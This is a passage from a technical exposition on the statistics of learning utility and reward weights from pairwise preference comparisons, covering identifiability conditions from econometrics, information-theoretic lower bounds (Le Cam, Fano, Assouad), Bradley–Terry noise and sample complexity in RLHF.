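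The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, so half of all pairs are informative. For (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), the angle is about 17 degrees, and 9% of pairs are informative. At 0.18 degrees, q is 1 in 1,000, but the vectors differ only by roughly as much as a helpfulness weight of 0.700 differs from one of 0.702, so confusing them hardly matters. If q is 1 in 1,000 because trade-off pairs are that rare, however, the learner may confuse a person who cares only about helpfulness with one who cares only about brevity. A passive learner can therefore estimate the weights well only if vectors that rarely disagree are also close together.

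### Support conditions in econometrics

The problem in the theorem also occurs in data that nobody designed, although the theorem's distribution looks contrived because nobody would deliberately write a questionnaire in which one option is always better in every respect. Econometricians have run into the problem and spent decades working out which conditions rule it out.

In a binary-choice model, an analyst might observe whether commuters take the bus or the car and how the two options differ in cost and travel time. These differences form the difference vector, and the analyst wants to find the weights on cost and time. Charles Manski, who introduced the maximum score method for this problem in 1975, assumed that the noise has a median of zero for every difference vector but let its shape and size vary freely. As with the freely varying error rates discussed earlier, even unlimited data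 then show which option is better but not by how much, so the identification problem is the same as with a noise-free respondent.

Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, give the condition for distinguishing the true weights from another vector b: the difference vectors for which the two imply different signs must have positive probability, meaning q must be above zero. When an interval of directions fits the data equally well, their program returns the midpoint.

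Checking every possible b would be impractical, so econometricians use conditions that cover all of them at once. Manski (1985), in *Semiparametric Analysis of Random Effects Linear Models from Binary Panel Data*, states two such conditions for difference vectors, in this case the changes in a person's circumstances between two dates:

1. The difference vectors don't all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. With two features, this means that they don't all lie on one line through the origin.
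2. At least one feature with a non-zero weight can differ by any amount, positive or negative, whatever the differences on the other features are. More precisely, its difference has a positive density everywhere, given the others.

Together, the conditions identify the weights up to scale. Pairs in which one outcome is better on everything can satisfy the first condition, as the difference vectors (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1) do, but they always violate the second. If x′ is ahead by 0.5 on brevity, the second condition requires that it sometimes be far enough behind on helpfulness to lose, and sometimes be behind by slightly less than that. The pairs must therefore include trade-offs at every rate of exchange. Manski notes that the first condition alone would be enough if the noise were known to be logistic.

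The second condition is stronger than necessary. Scores between 0 and 1 never satisfy it because they can't differ by more than 1, but difference vectors close to every direction are enough to identify the weights, as shown earlier. However, according to *Semiparametric Analysis of Discrete Response* (Manski, 1985), the weights aren't identifiable, even up to scale, if the features are bounded and the utility difference always stays some minimum distance from zero.

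In the example, changing the weight on helpfulness by t changes the utility difference by at most 2t, because each feature difference is between −1 and 1. Suppose the true weight is 0.7 and every pair in the data has a utility difference of at least 0.1 in either direction. Then no weight between 0.65 and 0.75 would reverse any answer, even though the pairs may well include trade-offs. So a developer who discards the pairs that annotators find too close to call, perhaps to get cleaner data, loses the answers that would have further narrowed the range of possible weights.

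### Features that come in steps

Many features can take only a few values, which also violates the second condition. Komarova (2009), in *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors*, lists age, years of education, number of children and gender as typical examples. Manski proved in 1988 that weights are generally not identifiable from such data. Finitely many difference vectors give finitely many lines, which cut the triangle of possible weights into pieces. With unlimited data, the analyst can learn which piece contains the true weights, but not where in the piece they are.

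Suppose that annotators rate helpfulness and brevity from one to five stars, and that utility is a weighted sum of the stars. Each difference in stars is then a whole number between −4 and 4, and the ranking of a trade-off pair can flip at only eleven values of w₁, the weight on helpfulness. The two nearest to 0.7 are 2/3 and 3/4, so a respondent with w₁ = 0.7 who compares every possible pair without error would reveal only that helpfulness counts for between two and three times as much as brevity. If w₁ were above 0.8, the respondent would reveal even less, because no ranking flips between 0.8 and 1.

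Komarova describes how to calculate the range that remains for each weight. The answers give a list of linear inequalities. The analyst eliminates one weight by combining each inequality that sets a minimum for it with each inequality that sets a maximum, then repeats this with the other weights until only one is left. The remaining inequalities give the exact range for that weight.

Standard methods such as logit and probit return a single estimate rather than such a range because they assume a particular shape for the noise. In one of Komarova's simulations, where the noise depended on the features, that assumption was wrong. Both estimates fell inside the set of possible weights but far from the weights that had generated the data.

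Continuous features solve this problem only in the limit of infinite data. Rosen and Ura (2023) point out in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* that support conditions like Manski's can't hold in the empirical distribution of a finite sample. Without further assumptions about the noise, any real dataset therefore leaves a range of weights possible.

### Where trade-off pairs might be missing

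Some trade-off pairs are likely if the features vary independently. With m features, and either outcome equally likely to be better on each, the probability that one outcome is better on all of them is 2/2ᵐ. This is 1/2 for two features and 1/512 for ten, so with ten features nearly all random pairs would be trade-off pairs.

Features often don't vary independently, though. If a developer pairs each response from a strong language model with one from a much weaker model, the strong model's response may be better on every feature in most pairs. Comparing products that differ mainly in overall quality would give similar data, at least if price isn't one of the features.

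The data can also contain many trade-offs but lack the ones the learner needs. Suppose the features are detail, length and politeness, and the more detailed answer is always the longer one. Politeness may conflict with both in many pairs. A person who cares only about detail and one who cares only about length would still make the same choice in every pair, so the theorem's argument applies to them unchanged. This seems the most realistic version of the problem, because a developer who checked the dataset for trade-offs would find many.

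This problem has two solutions besides finding a better distribution. A known noise model can make the uninformative pairs informative, and a learner that chooses its own pairs can ask about the missing trade-offs.

### Perfect predictions from the wrong weights

None of this affects the prediction error e1 as long as new pairs come from the same distribution. If one outcome in every pair is better on every feature, all weight vectors in the class predict every answer correctly. So e1 is zero for any learner, even one that ignores the data, while e2 may be as high as 2.

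More generally, if the truth is w and the learner returns w′, then e1 is the probability that the two disagree on a new pair, which (ties aside) is q. The kinds of pairs that the learner would mispredict also show up in its training data. A wrong candidate with an e1 of 1% has only a 0.004% chance of fitting 1,000 noise-free answers. This is why Ge and colleagues can show that linear utilities are efficiently learnable for prediction from noise-free answers, whatever the distribution. The learner can use linear programming to find a weight vector that fits the data, and any such vector will do.

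The guarantee no longer holds if someone uses the learned utility on other pairs. If the true weights are (0.7, 0.3) and the learner, having seen no trade-offs, returns (1/2, 1/2), the learned utility ranks B above A, although the respondent prefers A. If the new difference vectors point in uniformly random directions, this learner gets about 24% of trade-off pairs wrong. A learner that returned (0, 1), which fits the training data equally well, would get 74% of them wrong.

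Optimization leads to such pairs. In the earlier example, a language model can reach any mix of helpfulness and brevity whose squares sum to 1. More helpfulness then always means less brevity, so any two available outcomes form a trade-off pair. The best mix had a true utility of 0.76. Optimizing for the weights (1/2, 1/2) leads to a mix of about (0.71, 0.71), with a true utility of 0.71. Optimizing for the weights (0, 1) produces answers that are as brief as possible and no help at all, with a true utility of 0.30.

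## Two utilities under noisy answers

The proof by Ge and colleagues needs two respondents with different weights who give identical answers. Respondents who make mistakes rarely do this. Under Bradley–Terry, the frequency of each answer depends on the utility gap u(x′) − u(x), so two weight vectors that imply different gaps also imply different frequencies, and enough answers will distinguish them. Le Cam's method gives a lower bound on the number of answers needed. It extends the two-hypothesis argument to data that are similar but not identical under the two hypotheses.

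### From learning to testing

Let w and w′ be weight vectors a distance D apart. Suppose a learner gets within D/2 of the true vector at least 95% of the time, whichever of the two is true. Then we can test which one is true by picking the vector closer to the learner's estimate, and this test is wrong at most 5% of the time in either case. So if no test using n answers is that reliable, no learner using n answers is that accurate.

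To see how reliable a test can be, let P(y) be the probability of the whole set of answers y when the truth is w, and Q(y) the probability when it is w′. The test can pick w′ when the truth is w, or w when the truth is w′. The sum of these two error probabilities is smallest if the test always picks the vector that makes the observed answers more probable. The sum is then

Σ min(P(y), Q(y)) = 1 − TV(P, Q).

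TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is 0 if P and Q are the same and 1 if they never produce the same data. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) gives this identity as Le Cam's lemma. In the noise-free proof, TV was 0, so the errors summed to 1 and one of them had to be at least 1/2.

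Total variation is awkward to calculate for many answers at once. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The KL divergence between w and w′ is the average amount by which the log-probability of the data under w exceeds that under w′ when the truth is w. Probabilities of independent answers multiply, so their logarithms add, and n answers about the same pair have n times the KL of one answer. If the answers concern different pairs, we add up the KL for each. If the learner chooses pairs as it goes along, we multiply each pair's KL by the expected number of times the learner asks about it before adding, as *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) explains.

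The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality connects the two measures. If KL is the divergence for one answer, the two error probabilities of any test satisfy

error₁ + error₂ ≥ ½ exp(−n·KL).

We can prove the bound by writing P(y)Q(y) as min(P(y), Q(y)) times max(P(y), Q(y)) for every y. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of Σ√(P(y)Q(y)) is then at most Σ min(P(y), Q(y)) times Σ max(P(y), Q(y)), and the second factor is at most 2. The sum Σ√(P(y)Q(y)) is also the average of √(Q(y)/P(y)) under P, which is at least exp(−½KL(P‖Q)) by Jensen's inequality. Squaring this lower bound and dividing by 2 gives the result. The sum of the errors doesn't depend on which hypothesis comes first, so we can use the smaller of KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P).

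If each error is at most 5%, their sum is at most 0.1. So exp(−n·KL) can be at most 0.2, and n must be at least 1.61/KL.

### Which of two nearly equal outcomes is better

Suppose the gap is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the noise scale is 1. The respondent picks the better outcome 52.5% of the time. For gaps of +δ and −δ, the KL divergence between the two distributions of a single answer is δ·tanh(δ/2), or about δ²/2 when δ is small. For δ = 0.1 it is 0.0050, so any test needs at least 323 comparisons. If the gap is ±0.01, the minimum rises to about 32,000, because a gap ten times smaller makes the divergence about a hundred times smaller.

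These figures are too low by a constant factor. For a gap of ±0.1, the inequality gives a minimum of 323 answers, but the best test, which follows the majority of answers, needs about 1,080 to be wrong only 5% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the ½ in the inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) replaces it with 0.69, which raises the minimum to 388.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the same problem with Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), and its formula gives a lower bound of 325 comparisons. The two inequalities give more different bounds when the allowed error is smaller. For an error of at most 1%, the bound is 645 comparisons with Bretagnolle–Huber and only 385 with Pinsker. Pinsker's bound never exceeds 2 divided by the KL per comparison, here about 400, however small the allowed error. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker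 is tighter than the stronger form of Bretagnolle–Huber, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), while the total KL is below about 1.6.

The two hypotheses can depend on n. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers an annotator who gives a particular answer with probability (1 + cη)/2, where η is unknown, and compares η = 0 with η = 1/(c√n). The gap between these values shrinks as n grows, at a rate that keeps the total KL near 1/2, so they never become easy to distinguish. Every estimate of η therefore has a worst-case expected error of at least about 0.15/(c√n). Halving this lower bound requires four times as many answers.

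### How large a large gap is

Near-ties make the sign of a gap hard to determine, but the size of a gap is easiest to measure near zero, where the logistic function is steepest. By this bound, distinguishing a gap of −0.5 from one of 0.5 takes at least 14 comparisons, while distinguishing 10 from 11 takes at least 134,000.

Even utility gaps of 10 and 20 are hard to tell apart. With a gap of 10, the respondent picks the worse outcome about once in 22,000 comparisons, and with a gap of 20, about once in 485 million. The smaller KL divergence between the two answer distributions is 0.000045, so the learner needs at least about 35,500 comparisons. A simple test is to conclude that the gap is 10 if the respondent ever makes a mistake. If the gap is 10, this test needs about 66,000 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake.

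We can derive the general pattern from the definition of KL. Let the gap be a or b, with 0 < a < b, and let p = σ(a) and q = σ(b) be the probabilities that the respondent picks the better outcome. Then

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The second term is negative because mistakes are rarer with the larger gap. The first term is less than log(1/p) = log(1 + exp(−a)), which is less than exp(−a). So the learner needs more than 1.61·exp(a) comparisons, however large b is. This bound is 239 for a = 5 and about 5.3 million for a = 15.

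The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the utility gap relative to the noise scale. With a noise scale of 0.1, a utility difference of 1 gives log-odds of 10. So the exponential growth also arises in a class whose weights sum to 1, if the noise is small enough.

The same factor appears in theories of RLHF. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) reports that all earlier guarantees for online RLHF, in which annotators judge new responses during training, required a number of comparisons exponential in the reward range R_max. It attributes this to the flat ends of the logistic function. The error in an estimated reward difference is roughly the error in the estimated probability divided by the function's slope, which is about exp(−R_max) at a gap of R_max. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity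 Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) shows that if all gaps are between −R and R, two gaps differ by at most 3 + exp(R) times the difference between their probabilities. At R = 10, this bound allows an error of 0.0001 in a frequency to produce an error of up to about 2.2 in the utility difference.

Fixed datasets have the same difficulty. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, but the constants in that guarantee worsen like exp(γH), where H is the range of the returns and γ is the steepness of the link function.

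### Avoiding the exponential cost

A learner that only wants the best outcome may not need to measure any large gap. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 8 and 10, and the learner knows which is worst but not which is best. If it compares each good response only with the bad one, both win nearly every time, and by Le Cam's bound it needs at least 5,500 comparisons, however it divides them, to identify the better one with 95% reliability. If it compares the good responses with each other, the better one wins 88% of the time, so the majority of three answers is enough.

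Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, prove a lower bound for an example of this kind, with rewards 0, r_max − 2 and r_max. One response in each comparison comes from the current language model and the other from a fixed reference model, which nearly always produces the bad response. If the reference model produces good responses rarely enough, then with probability at least 1/64 the language model remains clearly short of the optimum for up to exp(r_max)/2 rounds. The bound applies only to this way of collecting data. Li and Yan's own method compares responses from two successive versions of the language model, and its guarantee is polynomial in r_max when there are finitely many responses.

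Chen and colleagues replace the reference model in stages. Each stage compares new responses with those from the previous stage's model, which is enough to raise the reward by a constant amount. After about R_max stages, the reference model is good enough that no informative comparison involves a large reward gap. The number of comparisons in their guarantee grows like R_max⁷, which disproved a conjecture that exponential growth was unavoidable. However, R_max⁷ is larger than exp(R_max) for ranges between about 2 and 21, so the improvement is mainly for very wide ranges. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in three rounds, with a reward model as the annotator. Rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds when one response in each pair came from the initial model, but changed more when both came from the latest model.

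An experimenter who needs to know the size of a large gap can record response times as well as choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a psychological model in which evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when the gap is larger. In this model, the choices alone follow Bradley–Terry. With the paper's standard threshold, a respondent takes 0.2 time units on average when the log-odds are 10, and 0.1 when they are 20. About ten timed answers would distinguish these two cases, if the model is right and the experimenter knows how long people take to read the options. For linear utilities, Sawarni and colleagues show that the error of the usual estimate from choices grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, while the variance of their estimate from choices and times grows only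 linearly.

### When mistakes reveal the weights

Suppose x′ scores 1 higher than x on helpfulness and 0.5 higher on brevity, so noise-free answers would reveal nothing about the weights. Under Bradley–Terry with a noise scale of 1, the utility gap is 1 for a respondent with weights (1, 0) and 0.5 for one with weights (0, 1). The first respondent picks x′ 73.1% of the time and the second 62.2%.

The smaller KL divergence here is 0.026, so Le Cam's bound rules out a reliable test only when there are fewer than 62 comparisons. About 200 are enough if the learner chooses helpfulness when x′ wins more than 68% of the time. Noise makes it easy to distinguish two utilities that no amount of noiseless data could tell apart, because the probability of a mistake depends on the weights.

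The same holds with more features. Zhu and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood recovers the weights from Bradley–Terry answers if the difference vectors vary enough in every direction, even if the data include no trade-off pairs. Ge and colleagues extend this result to other known links that satisfy a curvature condition. Under Bradley–Terry, this condition holds only if the gaps are bounded, and its constant shrinks exponentially as the range of gaps widens, so the guarantee is weak for careful respondents.

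If the pairs do include the right trade-offs, a learner learns faster without noise. In *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) study a setting where the unknown is the mean of a normal distribution and the respondent prefers whichever of two random draws is closer to it. A noise-free answer shows on which side of the midpoint between the draws the mean lies. After n answers, the width of the remaining interval is proportional to 1/n, while the error of the usual estimators shrinks only like 1/√n. Ten times the accuracy therefore requires ten times as many noise-free answers, or a hundred times as many noisy ones. Jourdan and colleagues prove the faster rate under assumptions that they call restrictive.

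The same thing happens with helpfulness and brevity. If the weights at which the preference in each trade-off pair flips are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a thousand noise-free answers narrow the weight on helpfulness to an interval about 0.002 wide.

A learner can use a respondent's mistakes only if it knows how they arise. Suppose the noise scale in the first example is really 2. A respondent who cares only about helpfulness then has log-odds of 0.5 and picks x′ 62.2% of the time. A learner that assumes a scale of 1 will conclude that the respondent cares only about brevity, and further answers will make it more certain. In this example, a second pair with a different difference vector, such as (0.5, 1), would reveal that the assumed scale is wrong. The shape of the link also matters. If the answers follow Bradley–Terry with a scale of 1 but the learner assumes a standard Gaussian link,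 it interprets a frequency of 73.1% as a gap of 0.62 and gives helpfulness a weight of 0.23 instead of the true weight of 1.

Sun and colleagues show that the logistic link results if annotators' biases are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side. The Gaussian link results if the difference between two biases is Gaussian. It's hard to see how a developer could know which link is right, and no one can tell from a single pair.

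### A pair chosen to be nearly a tie

Without noise, linear utilities can be learned efficiently for prediction, whatever the distribution of pairs. Ge and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when answers are noisy and the link function is continuous at zero, as it is in both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

Their proof puts all the data on one pair with nearly identical features. Because F is continuous at zero and F(0) = 1/2, a short enough difference vector keeps the probability of a correct answer at or below 1/2 + t₀, for any t₀ > 0. They set t₀ = exp(−1/ε), where ε is the tolerated prediction error, and conclude that the learner needs on the order of 1/t₀ = exp(1/ε) answers. Learning is therefore not efficient, because this number is exponential in 1/ε.

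The proof leaves out the requirement that the pair be a trade-off pair, without which the learner could predict the answer with no data. For example, if the difference vector is (−s, s) for some small s, the gap is −s for a respondent with weights (1, 0) and +s for one with weights (0, 1), and the learner has to find its sign.

The lower bound of 1/t₀ is also weaker than it could be. For probabilities of 1/2 + t₀ and 1/2 − t₀, the KL divergence is about 8t₀², so the learner needs about 0.2/t₀² answers by Le Cam's bound. If ε is 0.1, 1/t₀ is about 22,000, but the learner needs at least 98 million answers. The smaller figure is still a valid lower bound, so the theorem's conclusion stands.

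The proof supports a stronger conclusion, that no finite sample size is enough for PAC learning. PAC learning requires one sample size for all distributions, so we can choose the pair after the sample size is fixed. For a million answers, we can set s to 0.0001. Under Bradley–Terry the total KL is then only 0.005, so by Pinsker's inequality TV is at most 0.05 and the two errors sum to at least 0.95. For one of the two respondents, the learner therefore orders the pair wrongly with probability at least 0.475. Since the distribution contains only this pair, a wrong ordering makes e1 equal to 1, which exceeds any tolerance below 1.

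The argument works for every link that is continuous at zero, because the TV of n independent answers is at most n times that of one answer, and the TV of one answer goes to zero with s. So no finite number of answers is enough for all distributions, and the class is not learnable for prediction, even inefficiently. The exponential in the theorem comes only from the choice of t₀. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* holds the gap fixed and reaches a similar conclusion, that no sample size guarantees the right sign if respondents' attention to the difference between the options can be arbitrarily weak.

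For any particular pair of utilities, some finite number of answers is enough to tell them apart. The impossibility also disappears if the error rate stays below one half by a fixed margin, however small the utility gap between the options. For example, a respondent who answers wrongly one time in ten, regardless of the options, has a link function that jumps at zero, and Ge and colleagues point to efficient algorithms for this kind of noise.

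### What a wrong prediction costs

The two outcomes in this proof differ by 0.0001 in utility, so choosing the worse one loses only 0.0001, but it counts as a complete failure under prediction error.

We can instead measure the expected loss of utility. A learner that follows the majority of n Bradley–Terry answers about a single pair is often wrong when the utility gap is tiny, but those mistakes lose little utility, and it is rarely wrong when the gap is large. The expected loss is greatest at a gap in between, where it is about 0.34/√n with a noise scale of 1, or 0.0034 for 10,000 answers. A single sample size therefore does work for every such pair on this measure, and the impossibility no longer holds.

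This seems a good reply as long as the learned utility is used only on similar pairs. On other pairs, the wrong weights can still lead to a large loss of utility. The reply also assumes that answers split evenly because the outcomes are almost equally good. In the model of *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, an even split can also mean that annotators paid little attention to a large difference, in which case a wrong prediction loses a lot of utility.

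Another approach is to restrict the set of possible rewards. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) notes that near-zero reward gaps give nearly indistinguishable preference signals. Under its conditions, the loss from acting on a wrong reward is either zero or above some fixed minimum, and the total loss in online RLHF then stays bounded however long training lasts.

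### Making near-ties rare

Ge and colleagues keep prediction error as the measure and restrict the distribution of pairs. Let η be the probability that the respondent gives the wrong answer for a given pair. The Tsybakov noise condition requires that, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

Pr(η ≥ ½ − t) ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)),

where A is positive and α is between 0 and 1. The left side is the share of pairs for which the answer is within t of a coin toss. With α = 1/2 the exponent is 1, so halving t must at least halve the upper limit on this share.

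Under Bradley–Terry with a noise scale of 1, an error rate within t of one half means a gap of at most about 4t in size. If gaps are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 4% of pairs have a gap within 0.04 of zero, and therefore an error rate above 49%. Halving t halves this share, so the condition holds with α = 1/2 and A a little above 4. If the distribution instead puts all its weight on one near-tie with an error rate of 49.99%, A must be about 10,000, and it grows without bound as the tie gets closer.

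Their positive theorem combines this condition with an existing algorithm for learning halfspaces (sets of points on one side of a plane through the origin). The number of answers required grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent increases as α gets smaller. The algorithm doesn't take the link as input. The distribution must also be "well-behaved", meaning that its density in every three-dimensional projection has an upper limit everywhere and a positive lower limit near the origin, and that extreme values are exponentially rare. The algorithm also requires the same spread in every direction, so features between 0 and 1 have to be rescaled first.

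The printed proof that well-behaved pairs satisfy the Tsybakov condition is incomplete. It bounds the probability that the utility gap is below a small number h by 8Uh³ + exp(1 − h/β), where U is the upper limit on the density and β describes how fast the tails fall off. As h goes to zero, the second term approaches e, about 2.7, so the bound exceeds 1 and does not constrain the probability.

The error comes from using h as the cut-off in all three dimensions of the projection. We can fix it by using h only in the direction that determines the utility gap and a larger cut-off H in the other two. The bound becomes 8UhH² + 2exp(1 − H/β). If H grows in proportion to log(1/h) as h shrinks, both terms go to zero almost as fast as h, which gives the Tsybakov condition with α just below 1/2.

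Whether real comparison data meet the Tsybakov condition depends on how developers form the pairs. If both responses come from the same language model at the same stage of training, many pairs may be nearly tied. Chen and colleagues recommend closely matched responses because pairs with a large gap teach the learner little. The condition allows closely matched pairs if the share of near-ties falls quickly enough as the gap approaches zero.

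## How the number of features and the hypothesis class set the number of comparisons

The proofs so far compared two weight vectors, and the lower bounds they gave hardly depended on the number of features m. A reward model may have thousands of features, so a bound that is the same for two features as for 3,000 is probably far too low. Proofs of bounds that depend on m use many candidate weight vectors at once.

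### One candidate for each feature

The simplest example uses the uninformative pairs, in which one outcome is better on every feature, and m respondents who each care about a different single feature. Any two of their weight vectors, (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, are √2 apart, so an estimate can have an e2 below 1/2 for at most one respondent. As with two respondents, the estimate has the same distribution whoever is answering. The m probabilities of an e2 below 1/2 therefore sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/m. For at least one respondent, e2 is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1 − 1/m. This lower bound is 1/2 for two features, as before, and 0.9 for ten.

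The expected error grows much less. Any estimate has an average squared distance of at least 1 − 1/m from the m vectors, so at least one respondent has an expected e2 at least that large. As noted earlier, the error from equal weights never exceeds this bound, so going from two features to thousands raises the smallest achievable worst-case error only from 0.5 to nearly 1. The number of features matters much more when the answers contain information, because the learner has to spread that information over all the weights.

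### Why two hypotheses miss the dimension

Suppose the m features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the respondent follows Bradley–Terry with a noise scale of 1. Two weight vectors a distance D apart each give a utility gap between the two options in a comparison. The KL divergence between the resulting distributions of one answer is at most one eighth of the squared difference between these gaps, because the second derivative of log(1 + exp(z)) never exceeds 1/4. Each feature difference has a variance of 1/6, so the squared difference between the gaps averages D²/6, and n answers have a KL divergence of at most nD²/48.

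Le Cam's method works only while the total KL is not much above 1, so D² and the resulting bound on e2 can be at most of order 1/n. This limit is the same whether the two vectors differ on two features or on all of them.

We can get a larger bound by making the learner choose among M hypotheses instead of two. Picking the right one takes about log₂ M bits of information, so if M grows exponentially with m, the learner needs a number of bits proportional to m.

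### Packings and Fano's inequality

A packing is a set of hypotheses that are all at least a fixed distance apart. To build one, we start by giving each of the m features a weight of 1/m and grouping the features into m/2 pairs. We then move a small weight h from one feature to the other within each pair, in either direction. The choice of direction in each pair gives 2^(m/2) weight vectors, some of which are close together.

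We then pick one vector, discard all those that differ from it in fewer than a quarter of the couples, pick another from the rest, and continue. By Hoeffding's inequality, each pick removes at most a fraction exp(−m/16) of the original set, so we can make at least exp(m/16) picks. Any two picked vectors are at squared distance at least mh².

Fano's inequality limits how well any test can identify the true hypothesis. If M hypotheses are equally likely, a test picks a wrong one with probability at least

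1 − (K + log 2)/log M,

where K is the largest KL divergence between the data under one of the hypotheses and the data under some fixed reference. We can use equal weights as the reference. Every vector in the packing is at a squared distance of mh² from it, so K is at most nmh²/48. With h² = 3/(4n), K is at most m/64, which is no more than a quarter of log M. The test is then wrong with probability at least 3/4 − 11.1/m.

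As in Le Cam's method, a learner that always came within half the minimum distance of the truth would also identify the right hypothesis. So for at least one vector in the packing, e2 is at least

mh²/4 = 3m/(16n)

with the same probability. For 100 features and 10,000 answers, this is an e2 of at least 0.0019 with probability at least 0.63. By comparison, equal weights have a squared length of 0.01. Two vectors that differ in only one couple, with the same h, would give a bound of 0.00015.

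In the construction, h can be at most 1/m, because a larger h would make some weights negative. The construction therefore requires at least 3m²/4 answers, or 7,500 for 100 features. With fewer answers we would have to use a smaller h, and the bound would be lower than the formula gives.

Assouad's method reaches the same order without a packing. It keeps all 2^(m/2) vectors and treats the direction of each couple's shift as a separate two-hypothesis problem. Suppose h² = 16/(3n) and every direction is equally likely. Reversing one couple's shift changes the distribution of the data by a KL divergence of at most 0.89, so by Pinsker's inequality the learner gets each direction wrong with probability at least 1/6. Each wrong direction adds at least 2h² to e2. Over m/2 couples, the expected e2 is therefore at least 0.89m/n if n is at least 16m²/3. For near-equal weights and very large n, the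 expected e2 of maximum likelihood is about 24(m − 1)/n, so the lower bound has the right dependence on m and n but is too small by a factor of about 27.

### How well the data cover each direction

This calculation assumed that all features vary equally, which is rarely true of real data. The coverage λ of a direction v, a vector of length 1 in the space of weights, is the average of (v·d)² over the difference vectors d in the data. In the example, λ was 1/6 for every v. By the same argument, the squared error is of order m/(λn) if all directions have coverage λ, and a direction with lower coverage adds proportionally more error. A noise scale of s multiplies the squared error by s².

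Coverage can depend on m. If each pair differs on only one feature, by at most 1, the average coverage per feature is at most 1/m. The error is then at least of order m²/n. Le Cam's method, which uses only two hypotheses, still gives a bound of order m/n, so a factor of m in such a bound can come from spreading the comparisons across the features.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a matching upper bound. With w for the true weights and ŵ for the maximum-likelihood estimate, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

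(ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w) ≤ C·(m + log(1/δ))/n.

Here Σ is the average of ddᵀ over the pairs in the data, and C depends on how large the weights and features can be. The left side is the average squared error in the estimated utility gaps of those pairs. This measure gives little weight to directions that the data cover poorly, so the guarantee holds for any set of pairs.

For a guarantee about e2, we divide the right side by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the coverage of the worst-covered direction. In an earlier example, more detailed answers were always longer. Suppose the differences in detail and length each have a variance of 1/6, and have a correlation of 0.99 with each other. The direction that shifts weight from detail to length then has a coverage of 1/600, so learning how the respondent divides weight between the two takes about 100 times as many answers as it would with uncorrelated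 features. With a correlation of 1, the coverage is zero and the guarantee no longer limits e2.

Ge and colleagues extend this result to other links under a curvature condition, that F′(z)² − F″(z)F(z) stays above some γ > 0. This makes the log-likelihood curve downwards in every direction that the data cover. Its slope at the true weights is random, with mean zero and size of order √(m/n), so its maximum can't be far from the true weights. The printed proof assumes that the density F′ never exceeds F, which is false for the Gaussian link, where F′/F is about 1.5 at a gap of −1. But all gaps in their class lie between −1 and 1, so the mistake affects only the constant. They also point out that the guarantee becomes uninformative if the two outcomes in every pair are nearly identical, because Σ then shrinks towards zero.

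In RLHF, annotators often rank K responses at once, and developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for this method, but n is now the number of rankings, so the extra comparisons don't improve the order of the guarantee.

A small error in this norm doesn't ensure good decisions either. Zhu and colleagues show that a policy which always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward can remain at least 0.1 short of the best possible expected reward, however many comparisons it learns from. The estimate for a response that rarely appears in the data is unreliable and may be the highest by chance. They solve this with a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the estimated reward of responses with little data. Under a condition on coverage, the shortfall in expected reward is then of order √((m + log(1/δ))/n).

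### Items with separate scores

In ordinary ranking of N items, each item has its own feature, so a difference vector has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. Its squared length is 2 for any N, so the average coverage of a direction falls in proportion to 1/N.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use packings to prove that the worst-case squared error of any estimate is at least of order N²/n, whichever pairs the experimenter compares. In the data-dependent norm, the error is of order N/n for every connected design. These results cover Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and similar models with bounded scores. Like the bound for weights, they require a minimum number of answers.

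The choice of pairs still makes a large difference. Suppose 100 items are almost equally good and 10,000 Bradley–Terry comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs. The maximum likelihood estimate then has a total expected squared error of about 2, or 0.02 per item. Using the same number of comparisons to compare every item with one reference item gives a total of about 3.9. Comparing only neighbours in a chain gives about 66, because the errors add up along the chain. The chain therefore needs more than 30 times as many comparisons as the even design for the same accuracy.

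Shah and colleagues express this effect through the eigenvalues of the comparison graph, which are the coverages for this kind of data. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) notes that their bounds are not sharp for every graph. For a chain, the upper bound on the squared error grows like N⁴/n and the lower bound like N³/n. The lower bound is the accurate one when the items are almost equally good.

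Shah and colleagues show that numeric ratings with Gaussian noise have the same dependence on N and n as comparisons, even though a comparison gives at most one bit. The choice between the two therefore depends only on how noisy each kind of answer is.

### Features that cancel

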